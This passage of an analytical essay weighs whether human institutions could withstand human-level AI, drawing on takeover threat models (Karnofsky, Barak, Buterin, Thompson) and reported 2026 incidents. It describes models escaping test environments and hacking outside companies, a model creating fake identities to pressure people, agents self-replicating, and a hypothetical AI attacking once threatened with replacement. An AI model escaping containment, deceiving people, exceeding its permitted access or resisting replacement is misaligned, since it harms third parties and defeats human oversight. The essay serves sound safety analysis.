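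Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange this without international monitors stopping it.

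Vermeer concludes that human extinction by AI would be very hard to cause but is possible, and that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people to support it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) also reports that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

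The study is limited as evidence about takeover because its threshold is human extinction. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed around a thousand people, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. An AI seeking control would not have to kill everyone in remote villages, and it could keep power workers at their posts by threatening or paying them. The second and third of Vermeer's requirements, control of physical systems and human helpers, might be enough for takeover.

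AI may not always need people for physical work, either. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The timing will depend on how many robots people have bought and how well they have secured them, so it need not coincide with superintelligence. Switching AI off will also do a lot of damage once hospitals and payment systems can't run without it.

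### When a stronger AI would rather trade

An AI that needs people has a reason to treat them tolerably even if it doesn't care about them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) works out how strong this reason is. He considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which it can either buy from people or steal from them.

In the first version of the model, people can punish theft, but they will do so only if the punishment costs them less than the harm from letting the theft pass. The AI foresees whether they will punish it, and steals the zinc rather than buying it only if they won't. Suppose a theft would cost people $1 billion. A government that could shut the AI down at a cost of $100 million has a credible threat. If so many businesses rely on the AI that shutting it down would cost $5 billion, the threat is not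 credible. People therefore protect themselves by remaining able to do without any particular AI. They also have to notice the theft, which Thompson assumes they do.

Thompson then lets the AI become too strong to punish. In one version there are rival AIs, and people can move their production from one AI's territory to another's. In the next a single AI rules and nobody can leave. In both, an AI that takes everything now will find less to take later, because people flee or stop bothering to produce. Let S be what it gains by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later period if it does, and T what it gets in every period if it takes only a moderate share. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on the next period relative to the present one. It will take the moderate share if

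δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60, δ has to be at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that trying to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals might make a powerful one more predatory.

In Thompson's bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance, which it will do if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of the trade to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is how much it values a later payoff relative to an immediate one. If the trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 6, β must be at least 0.6. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome is possible only if people can't impose credible punishments,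 they have no exit, and the AI is impatient.

This argument assumes that human output is worth having. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better than people at producing zinc might leave zinc production to them and use its computing power for harder work. With enough cheap robots, it might not need people to do that work. If the AI could get at least as much after robbing people as by taxing them (s ≥ T), no δ below 1 would satisfy the condition, however patient the AI was. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to limit the damage it did, but they would need something it wanted.

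His optimistic results also describe a world in which people have permanently lost control. He calls the AI that taxes everyone a "rational autocrat" and grants that it might be a rational slave-owner that provides food and healthcare to keep its workers productive. That is better than extinction, but it is still a takeover. Only the first version, in which governments can still punish, supports the relative-power premise.

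### Barak and the balance of power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in January 2025, Boaz Barak gives the most direct argument that relative power is what matters. His example is North Korea, whose leader, Kim Jong Un, he considers one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. The country is thought to have more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, as well as chemical and biological weapons. A state with these weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is now a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per capita, because other countries are much stronger.

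Barak applies the same reasoning to AI by treating intelligence, roughly, as a quantity of computing power. Attackers use some of it to do harm, defenders use some to keep people safe, and neutral parties use the rest to make money. The world is fairly orderly today because defenders have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI will make both sides more effective, so the order should last as long as defenders have much more intelligence than attackers.

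Barak accepts that AI may help one side more than the other. Suppose that of every 100 units of computing power, 24 are used for defence, 3 for attack and the rest for neither. Defenders then have an eight-to-one advantage, which stays the same if AI makes every unit ten times as effective. But if AI makes defence ten times as effective and attack 100 times, attackers lead by 300 to 240. Barak gives two reasons to doubt that attackers will gain so much. First, the difficulty of an attack probably rises faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. Second, attackers have often had enough intelligence already. At Pearl Harbor and on September 11, more intelligence would have helped the defenders, and the attackers might not have gone ahead if they had been better at predicting the results.

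Barak concedes that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if no others opposed it. But he claims there is "no single absolute level of intelligence" at which one misaligned AI means doom.

This supports a relaxed attitude to human-level AI. A few misaligned systems, surrounded by many sound ones and by governments with armies, would be in North Korea's position. But Barak's argument also implies that superintelligence is not a natural threshold. If the outcome depends on relative power, people can survive a misaligned superintelligence in a world full of aligned ones, while human-level AI could overwhelm a society with no AI to defend it, just as North Korea's arsenal would have done in the 1820s. A rule based on his reasoning would depend on how much of the world's AI people could trust. It might become strict well before superintelligence if one developer's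 doubtful model did most of the world's work, or stay lenient for longer if many trustworthy AIs kept each other in check.

A proponent of a late threshold could reply that superintelligence changes the basis for trusting an AI. Experts have some chance of finding out whether an AI is aligned while they can still check its work, but they lose that chance once it is superintelligent. This is a reasonable repair, but it bases the threshold on the ability to check AI, and an AI that deceives its examiners could defeat those checks before it reaches superintelligence.

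The comparison with North Korea also overstates the defenders' advantage. North Korea is a known adversary, and hospitals don't run on its software, whereas a misaligned AI might be among the 70 neutral units or among the defenders. If all the neutral units in the example joined the attackers, the attackers would have 73 units and the defenders 24 before AI amplified either side. Other countries have also only contained North Korea, and did not stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

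### When the defenders' AI has the same fault

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the most detailed picture of AI defending people. AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 covers the plains with factories, then kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

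Buterin estimates how much people could slow the spread of a plague. Better air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, tests that immediately tell people they are infected could cut it by three, and even simple ways to strengthen the immune system could cut it by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. These measures would reduce that to about one or fewer, so the disease would struggle to spread. Monitoring for new viral sequences would also make an attack hard to hide. Buterin doesn't expect people to come through a biological war with AI unharmed, but an AI that was already powerful might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

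He is optimistic about computer security too. If good bug-finding AI is available to everyone, developers can find the flaws in critical software before they release it. He wants people to protect themselves from manipulation with AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and analyses what they see. These defences would work together only if local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all their defences at once, and it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

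Buterin was writing about superintelligence, so if he is right, the case that human institutions could withstand human-level AI is even stronger. His defences need time, however, and he says his arguments are more compelling the later powerful AI arrives. Defenders also have to keep up. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens.

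The replies on the forum LessWrong focused on who would build the defences. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, pointed out that in the scenario's dark ending nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal AI to put on people's devices. Abram Demski, another researcher, wrote that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so they could fail to invent a defence that would stop a takeover, or build a poor version of it. He thought even thousands of AI companies might not help, because they would all train AI with similar methods and data.

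Having many AI systems is much less reassuring if they are nearly identical, because they can share the same fault. Suppose ten AI systems guard a country and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that most of the ten are misaligned is about 1 in 7,000. If any misalignment would come from a fault they all learned from the same kind of training, that chance is 1 in 10.

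Misaligned AIs might want different things from one another. Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people in return for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence. People would have a better chance of enforcing one with a human-level AI, because they could still check much of what it did.

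Tom Davidson defended Buterin in part. Employees who wanted to survive could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI's list lacked a good idea, the employees could suspect it of holding back and train it not to. Davidson also thought that factories and other infrastructure take so long to build that a six-month lead might not be decisive. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what counted as suspicious, though he conceded that real events would be messier than his story. Davidson's test is more promising for human-level AI than for superintelligence, because it works only if experts can think of the good ideas themselves.

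### If attack is cheaper than defence

The balance of power changes if destruction is easy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, as Barak states it, is that there is some level of technological development at which civilization will be devastated by default. For example, if somebody discovered how to make a weapon of mass destruction in a garage, having a hundred times as many defenders as attackers might not help, because one successful attacker would be enough.

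Barak rejects the hypothesis. As long as aligned superintelligences dominate, he expects them to be the first to discover dangerous technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, which would give people time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom's argument relied on governments having little capacity for prevention. In his view, the COVID-19 pandemic has since shown how quickly governments can mobilize and impose harsh restrictions.

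Both points have limits. Knowing about a weapon early helps only if a defence exists and people can afford it. Governments acted fast in the pandemic, but only after the virus had begun to spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, noted in the replies to Buterin that even the pandemic did not end risky laboratory research on viruses, let alone lead to massive investment in defences.

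Buterin accepts that the world is vulnerable in places, but he disagrees with the common assumption in discussions of the hypothesis that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could prevent disaster. He thinks a powerful AI could turn such a system against the people it was meant to protect, and that it is better to "armor the sheep" than to hunt all the wolves. Kokotajlo replied that this isn't always possible. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

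A cheap weapon would not by itself let an AI rule, since killing people is easier than governing them. The relative-power premise could therefore be true even in a vulnerable world. But worst-case assurance covers any unrecoverable disaster, and a human-level AI might cause one without taking power if it could help someone release the combination of pathogens in Vermeer's study. For AI with that ability, requiring assurance only at superintelligence would be too late, even if human institutions could win any contest for power.

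## How many human-level AIs together could overpower institutions

A single human-level AI that couldn't copy itself would have little chance against human institutions. It is harder to say what hundreds of millions of them could do together. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, most directly denies the relative-power premise in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he thinks AI could do this without being cleverer than people. He leaves aside whether AI would want to.

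### From one model to several hundred million workers

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system costs far more than running it, just as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than anyone spends on using it. So once the AI exists, its developer has enough computing power to run an enormous number of copies.

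To estimate how many, Karnofsky uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation AI of this kind would need. He supposes that it arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation that went into training would then be enough for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, which is about 300 million years. The developer could use it to run 300 million copies for a year each. If training took only three months, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once.

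The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky's figure for the computation each copy needs is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but he says her central assumptions, taken together, would give even more copies than his.

Several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. Karnofsky also expects the population to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. There might soon be billions of them, with an economy at least as big as the human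 one.

Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to Grace's point that a society is far more powerful than a genius, because he compares one society with another. He also avoids a dispute about what superior intelligence can achieve. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that someone could make the entire case for extreme concern about AI while assuming that it never becomes smarter than a human.

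### Newer estimates

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives more recent figures that include speed. Amodei expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, though he doesn't derive that number. The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which makes it at least modestly superhuman. His judgement that it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world therefore doesn't directly apply to human-level AI, but his figures for number and speed are still useful.

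Suppose a company runs 5 million copies at 20 times human speed. Each copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Together they do as much work as

5,000,000 × 20 × 168/40 = 420,000,000

full-time employees. At 10 times human speed the answer would be 210 million, and at 100 times it would be 2.1 billion.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has estimated how many agents hardware could support. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make, because a scarcity of this component limits chip production. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once.

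With the most capable models of October 2026, this hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents, which would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, it could support about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as the upper bound. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

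| Estimate | Copies at once | Speed multiplier | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | about 300 million | none | about 1.3 billion |
| Example within Amodei's range, for about 2027 | 5 million | 20 | 420 million |
| Li and Bye, most capable models | about 33–167 million | none | 140–700 million |
| Li and Bye, cheaper model | about 1.9 billion | none | about 8 billion |

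The 420 million in the example falls within Li and Bye's range for the most capable models, but the two figures measure different things. Li and Bye count the hours that agents could work on the world's new AI hardware, which many companies will share, while the example describes one model at one company. Multiplying Li and Bye's range by 20 to allow for speed would give 2.8 billion to 14 billion workers, but would probably overstate the total, because a faster copy usually takes up more of a chip and the same hardware can then run fewer copies. Li and Bye also warn that the quality of agents' work varies and that delays in building data centres could hold up the hardware.

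Even so, a population close to the one Karnofsky imagined for 2036 may be possible within a year or two of the end of 2026, at least by headcount. The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times in that year, so each unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

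### Work that more copies can't speed up

By headcount, 420 million workers would be enough for 4,200 Manhattan Projects. But most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories, which required physical labor that remote workers can't do.

Even intellectual work doesn't always go faster with more workers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

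Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 years, and 1% of the work has to happen in sequence. The project will take at least ten years at human speed, however many copies share the other 99%. Copies that think 20 times faster could cut those ten years to six months if the sequence consists entirely of thinking. If it consists of waiting for buildings to go up or for experiments to finish, thinking faster won't help much. Amodei allows for this when he writes that the response time of the physical world may limit the millions of copies he describes.

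Copies can also share blind spots, so if one copy overlooked a flaw in a takeover plan, the others might well overlook it too. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make teams of AIs more varied than human teams.

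*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam 2026) finds that extra agents often solve problems faster but add much less to the ability to solve harder ones. Naam, a futurist, reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This doesn't directly measure the value of extra agents, because experiments can be held up by many things besides a shortage of thinking. There is also some evidence that large numbers of agents can solve hard problems. The economics writer Noah Smith, who introduced Naam's essay, notes that people widely attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, to a large swarm of agents.

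The protection these limits give depends on what the AIs are trying to do. Inventing a new weapon may require a long series of experiments, but copies can easily divide up the work of talking to a million people, running thousands of businesses or looking for flaws in many computer systems. The number of copies therefore overstates their power by an amount that varies with the task, and nobody has measured it well. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate work.

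### Money, allies and the off switch

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off the computers AI runs on would make a takeover harder, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He expects people to create huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and to use them throughout the economy, perhaps even to operate robots and weapons. He thinks hostile AIs would mostly behave well during this time, much as a population might not rise up against its government until it sees a real chance of winning.

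The AIs could earn money, and they could recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. These people could own property and rent computers for the AIs, so the arrangement would look like ordinary business. The AIs could also appear to be working for a company while using its computers for their own purposes.

In Karnofsky's account, the AIs need at least one place that people can't or won't shut down. From there they could make more money, develop weapons and recruit more people. A government might hesitate to attack them if they could do enough damage in return, or if it wasn't clear how serious the threat was.

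The researcher Carl Shulman doesn't think people would be safe even if they ran only a few AIs. He describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone who can obtain a lot of computing power can create a lot of AIs. A single AI that escaped could make a few copies of itself, earn money and pay for more.

Karnofsky asks people who doubt that AI can be dangerous without a body to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Amodei adds that people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met.

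Each step in this account depends on people missing something or failing to act on it. Hiding would also be much harder for a large population than for a few copies. Li and Bye estimate that running tens or hundreds of millions of copies of even the most capable models would take about three years of the world's AI hardware production. Most copies would therefore have to stay in human-controlled data centres until late in the attempt, and Karnofsky concedes that people could attack or shut down the sites that hold most of the servers. His argument is more convincing for AIs that people depend on too heavily to switch off than for escaped AIs in hiding.

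If people did have to act, they might not have long. Suppose a government takes three days to decide whether to shut down a data centre. A copy running at 20 times human speed would have the equivalent of 1,440 hours to respond, or 36 working weeks of 40 hours each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They make its AI, Sable, not far beyond human level so that the plot doesn't depend on abilities nobody can picture. Sable escapes from the company that built it, obtains money and computing power, and gets people to help. An engineered disease later makes people dependent on AI for treatment, and Sable becomes a superintelligence only towards the end.

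Readers can't judge from a story how likely any of this is. If a plan had ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed about 11% of the time, although an AI might have more than one plan. Still, two writers who mainly fear superintelligence think AI could win even if it started well below that level.

### Whether the copies would act together

Large numbers don't bring power if nobody can organize them. In 1901 fewer than 200,000 British people ruled nearly 300 million Indians, with many Indians working for them. A hundred million AIs that each kept to their own tasks would threaten governments less than a much smaller number with a common plan.

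Copies of one model could make a common plan unusually easily. They have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so a bad goal in one copy is probably in the others too. Trammell notes that they can also start with the same information and share their results without years of education. They may not need to communicate much, since a copy can predict what the others will decide from what it would decide itself.

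This would remove one of the main weaknesses of human conspiracies, that a participant may report the plan. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 participants, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 23,000 if they decide independently, but 99% if they are copies that always decide alike.

Real copies would be less uniform than that, because they would have different instructions and see different things. Amodei observes that AI models show different personalities or behaviours in different circumstances. A copy assigned to look for sabotage might report a plan that another copy would join.

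Whether the copies would work together also depends on their goals. If every copy wants more zinc in the world, like the AI in Thompson's model, then any copy's success helps them all. But if each copy wants a high score on its own task, the copies have much less in common, and one could gain by betraying the others. Developers can make betrayal more likely by rewarding it, and they can make it harder for copies to plan together by restricting and recording their messages to each other.

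### Rival AIs and the balance of power

Karnofsky argues that if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to work together against them, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people, whoever owns the computers. In that case, it doesn't help that many companies and governments will have AI. He does consider it a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI that AIs with different owners might keep each other in check.

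The reply is right if the AIs work together, but that is a large assumption. Karnofsky's essay begins by supposing that people, for some strange reason, consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. If all the world's soldiers coordinated, they could overthrow every government too. Governments accept this danger because soldiers have different countries, families and beliefs, and because people have thousands of years of experience with what soldiers want.

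Someone who favours a late threshold can therefore agree that hundreds of millions of united AIs would win, and still doubt that they could unite. But the relative-power premise is about what AIs can do, so it holds only if they are unable to coordinate on this scale. If they could coordinate but probably wouldn't want to, people would already be relying on the AIs' motives.

Amodei shares Demski's worry that similar training could give rival AIs the same fault. He adds that training is so expensive that all of them may derive from a very small number of base models.

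Competition between companies provides some protection, because models of similar ability have some chance of catching each other's misbehaviour. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on its index of AI capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. These scores don't measure whether the models share a fault, though.

Suppose AIs do the work of 140 million full-time employees, the low end of Li and Bye's range, and a quarter of that work comes from a model with a bad goal. That model then has the equivalent of 35 million workers, against 105 million for the other AIs. If the same fault affects every model, people alone would face the equivalent of 140 million workers.

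In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky himself imagines a balance of power in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals today. People can measure how dangerous an AI is, and they stop any AI whose developer refuses to allow this. This is close to Barak's picture. It also requires good evidence about most AIs' motives while they are still at human level, which is earlier than a late threshold would demand it.

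### Catastrophe without takeover

Garriga-Alonso's reassurance was that no new model would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) adds a lower level, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

North Korea, Barak's example of a dangerous actor that others have contained, has something like a major strategic advantage. It could kill millions of people, and other governments are very reluctant to attack it. An AI in this position could use the same threat to stop people from shutting it down, which would give it time to become stronger.

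Amodei points out that seizing power requires an actor to be stronger than everyone else combined, but causing destruction takes much less strength if an attack is much harder to stop than to carry out. He was writing about people who misuse AI, but his point also applies to an AI acting for itself.

An AI that expected to lose would usually have little reason to attack, but it might do so if its prospects without attacking were also bad. For example, suppose an AI valued loyal work at 80, a successful attack at 100 and a failed one at 0. It would attack only if its chance of success were above 80%. If it learned that its developer was about to replace it, the value of loyal work might fall to 10, and any chance above 10% would be enough. Even if nine out of ten such attacks failed, the failed ones could kill many people.

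A threshold based on takeover could therefore be too high, because it would miss an AI that could help someone release the pathogens in Vermeer's study but couldn't take over. But a threshold based on a major strategic advantage may be too low for worst-case assurance, because people can recover from some catastrophes. Societies rebuilt after the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people. Many people would want very strong assurance against a disaster on that scale too, but they would have to argue for it from the number of deaths, since the damage to civilization wasn't permanent.

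Sotala also points out that an AI doesn't need to surpass people in general ability to gain a major strategic advantage. Being very good at one important thing, such as hacking or biotechnology, may be enough. A rule would have a chance of catching such an AI only if it included tests for those particular abilities, not just for general intelligence.

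## What tests and incidents show about the balance of power

In 2026 several AI systems broke into real organizations, so people can now judge the relative-power premise by actual incidents as well as by comparing AI with corporations, colonial armies and North Korea. None of these systems was superintelligent, and none is known to have been trying to take power. The break-ins are evidence about parts of the premise, such as whether AI can get past an institution's defences and whether anyone notices when it does.

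### Break-ins during security tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organizations. The company later found a fourth case.

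All four incidents happened during exercises that require a model to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one of them to reach a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

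Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no goal beyond the assigned task and no coordination between copies.

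AI below superintelligence can break into organizations that never agreed to be part of a test, but that is far short of defeating an institution. Anthropic had asked the models to attack something and had left off the safeguards that come with its products, and in the first three cases the models needed only basic techniques. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. His argument fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

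The models weren't hiding, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives but makes these incidents a poor test of whether people would catch a hostile AI. Even without concealment, the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the models.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta's models also escaped a test environment. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to Axios, researchers later found that the OpenAI agents had built their own message board, which is more coordination than Anthropic found in any of its cases.

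The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its security tests, most of them by Mythos 5. According to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mythos also created fake online identities to try to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project. Karnofsky's account of a takeover depends on AIs getting people to help them. Mythos tried to get people's help by deceiving them, but the attempt isn't evidence that this would work on many people.

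### Attacks on well-protected systems

OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing.

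By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws.

This is a more severe test of the premise than the break-ins, because an institution under attack would rely on its best defences, not its weakest passwords. But the experts gave Astra only software to attack, whereas an organization's staff might notice an intruder, disconnect machines and restore backups. Defenders can also use this ability. In a separate test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

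OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misuse its ability. It took the hardest tasks from the exercise that led to the Hugging Face breach and added tempting, off-limits targets. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence for typical-case assurance but weak evidence for worst-case assurance, since Astra may have recognized the trap.

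Astra was released to the public 27 days after the first warning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had by then significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking.

### Flaws in shared cryptography

A break-in at one company leaves everyone else's defences intact, but a flaw in cryptography may weaken many organisations' defences at once, because banks, hospitals and governments rely on the same few mathematical methods to keep data private and to check who sent it.

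Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected.

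Barak predicted that AI on the defenders' side would discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. The two companies' discoveries are an early example, made with AI below superintelligence. But this worked because both companies told the US government what they had found. Since two teams made such discoveries separately, a third could too, and it might not tell anyone.

How much the warning helps depends on how fast people can replace the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most hospitals and local governments will presumably take longer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography. Green's reason was that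 the world was already moving to new methods, so people could test them thoroughly before relying on them. He thought this would not hold if AI undermined all the mathematical problems on which such methods could rest.

The joint statement doesn't reveal how much of the work the models did alone or how practical an attack would be. It is evidence that AI can help find weaknesses in something nearly every institution depends on, but not that an AI could use them to bring those institutions down.

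### Copies that spread by themselves

An AI that could copy itself onto other people's machines would be harder to switch off. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills this would take, such as buying computing power and passing financial services' identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were fairly good at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

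Researchers at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, later tested several of the steps together. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed models to break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an AI on it. Success rates rose quickly from one release to the next:

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
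|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The Claude and GPT models were copying Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download, because they had no access to their own. Qwen models also copied themselves, the most successful in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, a Qwen model in Canada copied itself to a machine in the United States, and further copies then reached Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

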